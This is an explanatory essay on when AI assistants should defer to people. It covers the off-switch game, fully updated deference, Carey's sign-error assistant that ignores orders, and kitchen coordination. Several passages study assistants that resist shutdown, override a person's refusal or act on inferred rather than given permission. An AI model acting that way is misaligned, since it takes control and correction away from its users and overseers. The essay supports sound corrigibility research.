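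Suppose a person likes her coffee either black or with sugar, and orders the one she prefers four times out of five. The assistant starts out considering the two preferences equally likely. She orders black coffee five times and then asks for sugar. The odds that she prefers black are now 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1, so the assistant ignores her latest order and serves the coffee black. If the model is right, she will nearly always be glad. But in the model her taste never changes, so the assistant can only interpret a change of mind as a series of mistakes. If she did come to prefer sugar, she would have to order it six times to be sure of getting it.

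Milli and colleagues then gave simulated assistants the wrong list of features. With irrelevant features added, the assistant obeyed more often than it would have with the right list, but still eventually reached the largest possible advantage over blind obedience. With features missing, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than blind obedience. In the extreme case, the assistant will never follow an order because none of the objectives it considers makes that order the best choice. One of their examples would fit a heating system with three settings: cooler, unchanged and warmer. If the assistant assumes that the person either always prefers more heat or always prefers less, and doesn't consider that she may find some temperature comfortable, it will never obey an order to leave the heating unchanged.

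They also offer a test for missing features. It uses a simpler inferring assistant, which picks the weights that best explain her orders and ignores the starting probabilities. With the right features, this assistant would follow almost any order if that order were its only evidence. So it obeys her first ten orders regardless and calculates what share of them it would have followed if each were its only evidence. If the share is clearly below 1, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it goes on obeying. In simulations, this assistant earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The test helps with the person who takes out flour when the assistant's list has only soup and sandwiches, because it checks whether the list can explain her behaviour at all.

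Milli and colleagues conclude, with support from a proof, that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. But they also conclude, based on simulations, that designers should err on the side of obedience while models of people remain poor.

### What a guarantee of deference requires

The result for a faultless judge resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth's paper examines what must be true of an assistant for either result to apply.

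One condition is that the assistant maximises expected utility, weighting each outcome by its probability alone. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and there is evidence that they describe many people better than expected utility maximisation does. A designer might want an assistant to share this caution, but such an assistant can have reason to refuse free information, because it gives extra weight to the possibility that the information will mislead it. The same can happen if the assistant uses probability ranges because it lacks the evidence for exact probabilities.

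The assistant must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes too much computation in general, so real assistants will approximate it. Neth argues that an assistant that assigns any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situations, do better to reject the information.

It is easiest to see how the last condition, that her answer reveals what she actually prefers, could fail. The assistant may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Neth considers the assistant that is 90 per cent sure she will like the hotel, with values from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40. If a share *ε* of her answers is misleading, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so the assistant should book without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant should also book without asking.

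Good's theorem still holds in this example, because deferring to an answer is different from learning it. If 2 per cent of her answers mislead, waiting is worth slightly less than 40. Asking and then deciding freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book whether she said yes or no. The same distinction explains the 31 per cent threshold in the first hotel example. Booking and waiting lead to different results only when she says no, so booking is better exactly when the assistant would still expect the hotel to be good for her after she says no. An assistant that can ignore her answer always has a reason to listen when listening is free, but she can no longer stop it by saying no.

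Neth agrees that an assistant should overrule a person who is probably mistaken, as the toddler example suggests, if the assistant's starting probabilities are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down exactly what people want, since the assistant would defer whenever it was wrong. If deference depends on the starting probabilities, designers have to get those right, which may be just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an assistant has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the assistant is confident enough in the plan and thinks it might misread people's answers, it will go ahead without asking.

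Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error weakens the case for waiting. Neth shows how little error it takes when the assistant is confident. In the hotel example, skipping the question loses at most half a point by the assistant's own estimate. The serious cases are those in which the assistant's confidence is misplaced and the result is permanent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the same concern with a different model, in which the person first signals a preference and the assistant uses it to estimate what the action is worth to her. If she is less than fully rational, the assistant leaves its off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty.

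### When the assistant knows something she does not

Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information that the assistant has. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

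| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which yields 1 point on average. The pair averages 1.75 points if the assistant asks only about modern code and immediately runs legacy code, where the worst outcome is −1. So the best assistant here sometimes acts without asking, even though the person never makes a mistake.

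The assistant in this example can't tell her which type of code it has. If it could, she would approve only the code that matches her system, and the average would rise to 2. An assistant that asks for approval should therefore pass on what it knows about the action. Garber and colleagues show that letting the two exchange limited information, or giving her somewhat more information, never lowers the best average result, but it can have the odd effect of making the assistant defer less often.

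### Language models that decide whether to ask

An assistant built on a large language model faces these choices whenever a request leaves something out. Someone who asks for a flight to London may not mention her budget or how she feels about layovers. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation from the hotel example to such requests. The language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers. For each answer, it revises the probabilities and calculates the value of the best action it could then take. The value of the question is the average of those values minus the value of acting now. The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the burden of asking.

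They tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping, flight choice and a guessing game. The game mixed 100 animals, worth 1 point for a correct guess, with 15 diseases, worth 10. The alternatives were to ask a fixed number of questions or to keep asking until the model reported enough confidence, and Dong and colleagues tuned these separately for each cost. With Gemini, the net scores in the guessing game were:

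| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

Without any tuning, the rule did best when the penalty for asking was low. When the penalty was high, it asked too many questions, and at the highest penalty it would have done better to ask none. The model's probabilities may be part of the reason. They matched its actual accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, and an assistant that overestimates how much an answer will help will accept too large a penalty for asking.

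Sometimes the best way to find out what someone wants is to act and let her object. Suppose she loses 5 points if she cancels the hotel, and cancels whenever keeping it would lose her more than that. Booking first is then worth about 16.1 points. Asking first is worth 15, after subtracting 3 points for the question, so the assistant should book. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that makes this comparison and asks only when asking is worth more than acting and possibly being corrected.

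In a question-answering test of REVOIR, users asked the assistant ambiguous questions. When users could also correct its answers, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections. In a second test, the assistant planned household cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the unstated preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. That last gain seems to come from the examples, because without them REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, though with one-eleventh of the questions.

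More reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4-mini to reason before deciding whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to try to improve its answer to the question as asked. The users in their study were language models, so the results don't show how real people would react to being questioned or to having to correct a wrong answer.

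People only partly follow the theory when they ask each other for clarification. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose that people ask in proportion to their expected regret, which is how much they expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. The expected regret in the first hotel example is 8 points. In one experiment, 125 participants imagined a situation such as a bartender hearing a customer ask what drinks there are. When they did not know which kind of drink the customer preferred, they asked more often if the list of drinks was long, but recited the list if it was short.

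In a second experiment, 120 participants read requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet. The rating rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two cabinets instead of one, but did not rise further with three. Across the scenarios, ratings were only about 4.5 points higher when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. So people seem to ask whenever there is real doubt, and to consider the stakes less than the theory recommends. This may be sensible between friends, where asking is very little trouble. The experiments did not test how many questions people will accept from an assistant.

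### A procedure and how it fails

An assistant could choose between acting, asking and doing nothing as follows:

1. List the objectives the person might have, give each a probability, and keep some probability for an objective that is not on the list.
2. Find the action with the highest expected value. If the person could correct it afterwards, include the value of the correction and the cost of undoing the action.
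3. For each possible question, predict the answers, find the best action after each, and average the results, allowing for wrong answers.
4. Subtract what the question costs her.
5. If the best question is now worth more than both acting and doing nothing, ask it. Tell her anything relevant that she may not know, and settle beforehand whether a no is final.
6. Otherwise, act or do nothing, whichever has the higher expected value.

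The main weakness is that the assistant calculates the value of a question from the same belief that the question is supposed to correct. Suppose the hotel is really worth between −40 and 60, but the assistant believes it is worth between −10 and 90. The assistant then estimates that asking would gain only 0.5 points, when it would really gain 8. If the penalty for asking is 1 point, the assistant books without asking. An initial period of obedience, like the one Milli and colleagues tested, can help with this, but more careful arithmetic does not.

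Both language-model methods look only one question ahead, which can cause a different mistake: undervaluing questions that are useful only together. Suppose that a two-night booking is worth 10 points if the person is free on both nights and −12 otherwise, and that she has an independent 50% chance of being free on each night. If the assistant learns only that she is free on the first night, it still expects to lose a point by booking. Each question therefore seems worthless by itself, although asking about both nights would be worth 2.5 points.

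The penalty for asking is also hard to set. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, but a person may mind the tenth interruption far more than the first. And because the assistant asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty, it will spend her money without asking if the hotel looks good enough. If she has told it never to do that, it has to apply her instruction before it starts the calculation.

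## Whether a reason to defer remains once the objective is known

An assistant in the off-switch game waits for the person because her answer might change what it ought to do. Suppose it has learned that an action is worth between 30 and 50 points to her, with every value equally likely. The action is then certain to be good for her, and acting is worth 40 points on average. If the assistant waits and she always judges correctly, she approves, and waiting is also worth 40. If she errs with probability *e* and the assistant obeys her, waiting is worth 40(1 − *e*), which is 39.6 points if she errs once in a hundred and 36 if she errs once in ten.

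This assistant doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to her, but it knows which answer is correct, and that is enough to remove its reason to ask. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out that an assistant with no doubt left is indifferent between proposing an action and taking it, provided that asking has no drawbacks and she never makes mistakes. Any drawback or mistake then counts against asking.

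An assistant that wrongly believes it knows a person's objective exactly will reason the same way as one that does know it, and will also conclude that it needs no off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark in a footnote that one might suppose exact knowledge makes an off switch unnecessary, because the assistant will always do what the person wants.

### The problem of fully updated deference

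Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, described this difficulty in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference website Arbital. He begins with the hopeful argument that an assistant unsure of its objective will want people to switch it off when they see it going wrong.

In a kitchen version, the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to want soup, salad or cake. It also believes she knows which one she wants and could make it herself. When it starts making soup, she reaches for the off switch, so it rules out soup and gives salad and cake 50 per cent each. Suppose the right dish is worth 10 if the assistant cooks it and 6 if she does, and a wrong dish is worth nothing (the numbers are invented).

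| What the assistant can do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go on with the soup | 0 |
| Switch to salad | 5 |
| Switch to cake | 5 |
| Make half a portion of each | 5 |
| Let her switch it off and cook for herself | 6 |
| Stay on, find out which dish she wants and cook that | 10, less the cost of finding out |

Yudkowsky first considers only the options above the last row. Among those, the assistant prefers to let her switch it off whenever

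½ · *U*₂(*u*) + ½ · *U*₃(*u*) < ½ · *U*₂(*v*₂) + ½ · *U*₃(*v*₃),

where *U*₂ and *U*₃ are the two remaining objectives, *u* is the best outcome the assistant can reach on its present belief, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the outcomes she would reach under each objective. In the kitchen this is 5 < 6. The assistant can think itself the better cook and still defer, because only she knows what to cook. The more objectives remain, the stronger this reason becomes. With ten dishes left, a guess would be worth only 1.

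The last row shows that the argument fails. If finding out what she wants lowers the score by less than 4 points, the assistant does better to stop her from switching it off, find out, and then cook what she wants. Once it knows, it has no further reason to defer. Because it can foresee that it will find out, it also has a reason to resist beforehand.

Freedman and Gleave describe a small version of this in a game of 100 rounds. One action loses a point each round and another gains one. The assistant proposes the losing action, and the person tells it to shut off. If it obeys, the total is 0. If it instead stays on, does nothing that round and proposes the other action in the next, the pair can earn up to 99 points. They fix this by giving the person a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant on. An order to shut off then means that none of the assistant's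 actions is worth taking, so it loses nothing by obeying. The fix works as long as the assistant trusts the person to choose the right reply.

Yudkowsky explains why a designer could not keep the assistant deferring by making it believe that it can never find out which dish she wants. The assistant defers because it expects her to make the right dish, so watching her cook would show it which dish that is. It could learn nothing from her behaviour only if she did much the same thing whatever she wanted. Deferring would then be worthwhile only if what she did suited every objective she might still have, and in that case the assistant could probably find something that suited them all even better. If no observation could show which one she had, the assistant would eventually stop looking and maximise their average, behaving from then on as if it had a single fixed objective. It would also have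 a reason to resist a designer who wanted to correct the rule by which it learns.

None of this harms the person if the assistant ends up with the right objective. Yudkowsky accepts that if designers could write a starting belief that reliably led to what people want, they could let the assistant run. The problem he raises is for designers who expect to get that belief wrong and hope the assistant's uncertainty will let them correct it.

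### Being sure and mistaken

A defender of assistance games can reply that if the assistant is right that switching it off would leave the person worse off, she gets a better dinner because it stayed on. If the assistant is wrong, it has made a mistake, and more capable assistants should make fewer mistakes. On this view, fully updated deference is the ordinary problem of having accurate beliefs, not a special problem of uncertain objectives.

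Russell made a similar case in an exchange with Yudkowsky, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Alexander illustrates the problem with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to listen to people only until they tell it the colour. Russell objected that such a machine is completely certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its designer had given every objective other than coloured paperclips a probability of zero.

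Russell added that the true objective need not be on the list if something close enough is. If maximising a slightly wrong objective gave people 99.9 per cent of what the right one would, they would probably still be far better off than without help. That is true when closeness is measured by results, as he measures it. But an objective that closely matches the right one in its description can still produce much worse results. Hadfield-Menell proved, for example, that optimising an incomplete version of a person's preferences can make that person worse off without limit.

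Russell also argued that "stay on and keep observing" is itself an action. He saw no problem with it if it is certain to be harmless. But if the machine might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it can't be sure that people would let it continue, so it has a reason to ask. Yudkowsky replied that the machine doesn't need to be certain of anything. It stops exploring once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, and because it can predict that point, it can protect itself long before reaching it. This reply answers the argument about certainty, but for now an assistant that considers the disruption it causes still has a reason to ask.

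More capable assistants make fewer errors in calculation, but not fewer errors in the assumptions they start with. Uncertainty makes an assistant careful while it infers what a person wants, but it doesn't correct the rule the assistant uses to infer this. If that rule is wrong, watching the person for longer can make the inference worse.

In the discussion under Freedman and Gleave's post, Gleave gives the example of a person who asks for chocolate ice cream while the assistant is convinced that she loves vanilla but is reluctant to admit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant expects a person who wants vanilla to ask for chocolate 70 per cent of the time, and a person who wants chocolate to ask for it 60 per cent of the time. Each request for chocolate then multiplies the odds of vanilla by 7/6. After 20 such requests, an assistant that started at even odds is about 96 per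 cent sure that she wants vanilla. Adding more flavours to the preferences it considered would not have helped, because chocolate was already among them.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he thinks Russell is right unless an assistant could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, in which case Yudkowsky is right. This can clearly happen in small models. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, assistants with features missing from their lists kept disobeying good orders. Russell's best point is that writing a rule that learns what people value should be much easier than writing down the values, just as programming a method for square roots is easier than guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is probably simpler, but he denies that anyone has found it or that an assistant with a faulty rule would let people repair it.

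### A sign error and an ignored order

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error leads an assistant to disregard a person's orders. The assistant can choose a safe action, worth 1 to her, or a risky one, worth 2 or −50 depending on which of two equally likely hidden preferences she has. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error in the assistant's reward function adds the 52-point difference between 2 and −50 instead of subtracting it. The assistant then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders and whatever it infers from her orders.

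The faulty assistant meets a person for whom the risky action is disastrous 5 per cent of the time. This lowers the average result by 2.5 points. No case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders she gives. Carey then adds an off switch in several forms:

| Off switch | Best average result she can get |
|---|---|
| The assistant decides whether to obey it | Negative |
| It overrides the assistant | 0.9 |
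| It overrides the assistant, which can avoid the situations where the switch works | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0, because a working assistant shuts down too |
| The same, with a reward equal to what the assistant expects if it carries on | Positive if avoiding the switch costs a little, negative if it pays a little |

The 0.9 comes from a plan in which she orders the safe action and then tells the assistant to shut off if it does something else. This earns 1 point in the 90 per cent of cases without the error and nothing in the rest. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a 2025 post, proposes another way to remove the incentive to avoid the switch. It adds an option to reject changes without losing reward, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to avoid them, and a bonus for actions that accept them. The evidence so far comes from preliminary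 experiments in grid worlds.

Carey notes that a wrong starting belief can do the same damage as the sign error. The theorems on deference assume that the assistant has the correct probabilities for the person's objective after hearing her orders. If its starting belief or its reward function is wrong, those probabilities may never approach the truth. An assistant could avoid this by being uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey doubts that anyone could compute with such a belief.

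Milli and colleagues' test for missing features has a gap of the same kind. In the test, the assistant checks its model against the person's first orders. Carey imagines an assistant that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the person can no longer stop the assistant.

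Gleave answers that every method fails if someone implements it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. This is a fair defence of assistance games as a way of learning what people want, but a weaker defence of an off switch, which people need most when something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough to verify. The module should work even if the rest of the assistant is full of errors.

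### The price of a check

The possibility of such errors gives even a confident assistant a reason to defer. Suppose that an action is worth 40 points if the assistant is right about the objective, but there is a chance *p* that it is wrong and the action costs the person 100. Checking with her costs 2 points. If she never errs, a check saves 100*p* on average, so it pays once *p* is above 2 per cent. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, she also blocks some good actions and lets through some bad ones. Checking is then better than acting when

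100 · *p* · (1 − *e*) > 40 · (1 − *p*) · *e* + 2.

The threshold for *p* depends on how often she errs and how much a mistake by the assistant would cost:

| Her error rate | Mistake costs 100 | Mistake costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

An assistant that is nearly sure can thus have good reason to check before an action that might do serious harm, even with a person who is sometimes wrong. Sometimes it can get *p* from its own belief. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, a literal assistant that starts 90 per cent sure of the side shape can become only 94.7 per cent sure after seeing a block at the side. With these payoffs, the remaining 5.3 per cent doubt justifies a check as long as the person errs no more than about 7 per cent of the time.

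The harder case is an assistant that itself puts *p* at zero. Carey's faulty assistant would calculate that checking wastes 2 points. The estimate of *p* has to come from something other than the assistant's belief, such as its record. If 6 of the last 200 meals it was certain about were wrong, a designer can set *p* at 3 per cent for the next one, whatever the assistant calculates. Past meals may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar task, where *p* is probably higher. Her refusal also has to be final. Otherwise, an assistant convinced that she wants vanilla will ask, hear "chocolate" and serve vanilla anyway.

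### Facts that only one of them knows

An assistant can know a person's objective and still lack a fact about the situation. Suppose it knows that the person wants a dinner everyone at the table can eat, and that tomato soup would be worth 10 to her if everyone could eat it. Only she knows whether a friend who is allergic to tomatoes is coming. There is a 10 per cent chance that he is, in which case the soup would be worth −20. Making the soup without asking is worth 7 on average, but letting her decide is worth 9, because she would choose no soup, worth 0, if he were coming.

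Garber and colleagues prove how the value of deferring depends on what each party observes in their partially observable off-switch game. They call the assistant's observations redundant if the person, given her own observations, would learn nothing more about the situation from them. When they are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits for her. If her observations are redundant given the assistant's, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. Each result requires one party to know whatever the other knows about the situation, but not to know everything about it.

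In the original off-switch game, what the person privately knew was the objective. Once the assistant has learned the objective, deferring to her improves the result only if she knows something else that bears on the decision. If the assistant can read the friend's message saying whether he is coming, it knows everything she does and can decide about the soup without asking her. The proof covers a single decision by a rational person who can answer without spending time or effort. It measures success by the result the two achieve and doesn't address whether the person has a right to decide.

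### Knowing what she wants and having her permission

Philosophers have discussed that right mostly in medicine. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands the operation and its small risks, but he refuses because he thinks it isn't worth them. Groll assumes that everyone agrees the doctor should not operate, even if the operation would be good for Bob. The doctor could not avoid the problem by operating before Bob learned that he needed the tube, since Bob would have had no chance to refuse.

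Groll also imagines Sabina, who pays off her friend Ernest's debts. In one version, Ernest badly wants her to but hasn't got round to asking, and she pays without considering what he wants. Her attitude is still paternalistic, even though he gets what he wants. An assistant that has inferred his wish does better than Sabina in one respect, because it acts on that wish rather than satisfying it by luck.

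Yet Groll argues that someone can do what a person wants, because that person wants it, and still disrespect his will. He distinguishes a will that is substantively decisive, because it outweighs other considerations, from one that is structurally decisive, because it settles the matter without being weighed. Suppose a person refuses to let the assistant cook dinner, and it gives her refusal a weight of 50 and a good dinner a value of 40. It obeys her, and an observer would see nothing to object to. But it would have cooked despite her refusal if the dinner had been worth 60, so her will was only substantively decisive. Groll thinks a competent adult's will should be structurally decisive for decisions that belong to her. The will of someone who is not competent to make the decision still counts, but as a consideration to weigh. This explains why a self-driving car can take a toddler's wishes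 into account without letting her switch it off.

Being able to do the job better does not change this. Seana Shiffrin, whom Groll quotes, holds that people act paternalistically when they act because they know better, or could do better, in a matter over which someone else has authority, even if they have no concern for that person's welfare. An assistant that takes over because it is the better cook fits this description closely.

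An assistant might answer that it knows the person would agree if it asked her. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two objections to this kind of answer. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it, just as an athlete who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add no reason of its own. If she would agree to let the assistant use the stove because she wants soup, then the real reason is her wish for soup, which the assistant already knew about.

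Enoch raises these objections to answer them, and his examples are the strongest case against strictly separating knowledge from permission. In one, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent, but it seems right to go ahead because she would have consented. In another, someone is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a stranger with no time to explain holds him back against his will. A kitchen assistant could face a similar case if a pan caught fire while the person was out. Even if she had never authorised it to touch the stove, it would be absurd for it to let the house burn.

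Enoch accounts for these cases by separating two things that people value about autonomy. Non-alienation means that what happens to a person fits her own deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final say. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. Turning off the gas fits everything the absent owner cares about, and nobody could have reached her in time. But if she is in the next room and the assistant only wants to start dinner, her sovereignty is at stake, and predicting her answer can't replace asking her, however sure the assistant is.

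Grill, in *Respect for what?*, gives knowledge of preferences more weight. People sometimes choose one thing but prefer another, or would prefer something else if they knew the facts. Grill argues that respecting someone's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for informed and coherent preferences. On this view, an assistant that knows her preferences knows something morally relevant even before she chooses. But Grill has no single test for a person's will, so the assistant has to judge how much her choices and her different preferences each count. A mistaken assistant will also misjudge this, so the view suits friends and doctors better than an assistant whose errors nobody has measured.

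### Parts of the objective and limits on pursuing it

A designer might try to put permission into the objective after all. In a later article, Enoch argues that consent matters because autonomy is valuable, and that a life is better for being autonomous. If so, having control is one of the things the person cares about, and a complete reward function would include it. An assistant with the right weight for control would overrule her only when that was better for her, all things considered. But this requires the weight to be right, and a designer who could guarantee that would have little need for deference. The reasons to defer therefore differ in how they relate to the objective, and in what it takes to remove them:

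| Reason to defer | Relation to the objective | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may be wrong about the objective | A means of achieving it | A risk of error too small to justify a check |
| The person knows a relevant fact | A means of achieving it | The assistant learns the fact |
| She enjoys the task or values being in control | Part of it | A larger gain from taking over |
| She has not authorised the action | A limit on pursuing it | She authorises it |

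The assistant can weigh the reasons in the first three rows against the benefit of acting, but a limit has to hold however large that benefit is, which is difficult to express in a single reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the reward into five scores: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are so far apart that success at the task, which has an upper bound, can't make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The agent's reason to defer doesn't depend on being unsure of the objective, so it remains even when the agent knows the objective completely. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as an alternative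 to encoding all of human morality.

Even with a large penalty for acting without authorisation, the assistant must still judge whether the person has authorised the action. Suppose dinner is worth 40 and using the stove without authorisation carries a penalty of 1,000. If the assistant is 97 per cent sure that the person has authorised it, the expected penalty is 30, so it lights the stove. The designer could raise the penalty, but a sufficiently confident assistant would still go ahead. A firmer rule would require that the person has actually given permission, in a form that the assistant can look up but cannot infer or write for itself.

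## Dividing the work so that nothing is done twice

A person and her assistant have two jobs left before dinner, a soup and a salad, and each job takes one cook 20 minutes. The assistant knows that she wants both, cooks as well as she does and has her permission to help. If one of them makes the soup and the other makes the salad, dinner is ready in 20 minutes, and it doesn't matter who does which. But if each picks a job at random, half the time they pick the same one. If they both make soup, for example, the salad still has to be made afterward, so dinner takes 40 minutes, as long as she would have needed alone. On average they take 30 minutes, and the extra 10 come from duplicated effort, which is work that both parties do although one would have been enough.

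This happens because two joint plans are equally good and each party has followed half of a different one, even though neither misunderstood the objective or chose a bad job. A joint planner would pick one of the plans, but two separate planners with the same reward function can break the tie in opposite ways. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier discussed this problem for agents that share a utility function, along with two remedies: a designer can impose a convention, or the agents can learn to coordinate.

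The risk of a clash also affects which plan is worth choosing. Suppose the two could make a stew instead of soup and salad. The stew takes 25 minutes however they share the work, while soup and salad takes 20 minutes with coordination and an average of 30 without it. An assistant that takes coordination for granted will prefer soup and salad even when the stew would be faster on average. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* therefore makes the coordination mechanism part of the state that agents use in planning, so that a plan's value depends on how they will coordinate.

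### Announcing, watching and guessing

The assistant could announce that it will make the salad. If they spend a minute settling this, dinner is ready in 21 minutes. An assistant that can't speak could wait to see what she starts. If that takes 3 minutes, she finishes her job after 20 minutes and the assistant finishes the other after 23. Watching doesn't interrupt her, but neither of them will start if she is also waiting to see what the assistant does.

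The assistant could also start at once on its best guess and change jobs if she turns out to be doing the same one. If it guesses right with probability *q* and needs 3 minutes to notice a clash, dinner takes

20*q* + 23(1 − *q*) = 23 − 3*q* minutes on average.

To compare these options, we can use the measure of helpfulness that Freedman, Levine and colleagues define in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot's helpfulness is how much it reduces the steps or time a task takes, compared with the person working alone. In their example, a blueberry pie takes a person nine steps alone and six with a robot, so the robot saves three steps. To compare tasks of different sizes, they divide the saving by the largest saving that any joint plan could achieve, which is 20 minutes for this dinner.

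| How the assistant chooses its job | Average time | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without noticing a clash | 30 minutes | 50% |
| Waits to see what she starts | 23 | 85% |
| At random, but changes jobs if they clash | 21.5 | 92.5% |
| Announces its choice first | 21 | 95% |
| Guesses right 90% of the time and changes jobs if they clash | 20.3 | 98.5% |
| Follows a convention that she always keeps to | 20 | 100% |

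Starting on a guess is better than waiting, even if the guess is no better than a coin toss, because a wrong guess loses only the 3 minutes that waiting always loses. Waiting can be better if a wrong guess also does damage, such as using up the last tomatoes. With a coin toss, waiting is better once the damage takes more than 3 further minutes to put right. The person and the assistant also need to know which of them will switch jobs after a clash, because if both switch, they will clash again over the other job.

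A convention, such as her always making the soup, takes no time on evenings when she keeps to it. But if the assistant follows it without checking, the work takes 40 minutes instead of 20 whenever she decides to make the salad. Announcing is then better if she departs from the convention on more than one evening in twenty.

Researchers mostly study these remedies in simplified versions of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a cramped kitchen and cook and deliver dishes. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version that shows the person what the assistant intends to do. A separate program predicts the assistant's next few moves, and the game draws them as arrows and icons. If the arrows point right, right and up, the assistant is probably about to fill the pot in the top left corner, and the person can plan around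 that.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an assistant trained to work with several conventions. Twenty-five people tried it and three other assistants in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only this assistant beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner, though the result was only just statistically significant. Of 5,000 situations it encountered with these people, 2,349 were more than 50 per cent likely to fit one particular convention. In the rest, no convention was that likely, so an assistant can't rely on people to follow any one of them consistently.

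### Predicting the partner's next job

If the parties can't talk and have no convention, each can try to work out what the other is doing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this, Bayesian Delegation, in *Too many cooks*. It infers which job a person is doing now, using the same noisy-choice rule that an assistant can use to infer which dish she wants.

Each cook keeps a belief about the whole allocation of jobs, including its own. With two cooks and two jobs there are four possible allocations, because they may split the jobs or both work on the same one. After each step, the cook multiplies the probability of each allocation by how likely everyone's moves would be under it:

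P(allocation | moves) ∝ P(allocation) · Π exp(*β* · *Q*(*s*, move; job)),

where the product runs over all cooks and all steps so far, and *Q* is the value of a move for someone doing that job. The cook then acts on the most probable allocation.

Suppose a person and an assistant have tomatoes and lettuce to chop, and that before either of them moves, they are more likely to split the jobs than not. At each step, she is three times as likely to move towards the tomatoes when they are her job as when they are not (the numbers are invented). The assistant stands still and watches.

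| Allocation | At the start | After one step towards the tomatoes | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chops tomatoes, it chops lettuce | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| She chops lettuce, it chops tomatoes | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Both chop tomatoes | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Both chop lettuce | 10% | 5% | 2% |

After a single step, the assistant has good reason to start on the lettuce. When it does, it counts its own move as further evidence for the first allocation, even though it already knows what it intends to do. Both cooks use only the moves they can both see, so they work from the same evidence, which helps their beliefs converge.

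The allocation also affects how the assistant moves. If the cooks have different jobs, the assistant plans a route around the other cook. If they share a job, it plans as if a central planner controlled both cooks, then carries out its own part. This joint planning is necessary when only one cook can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife.

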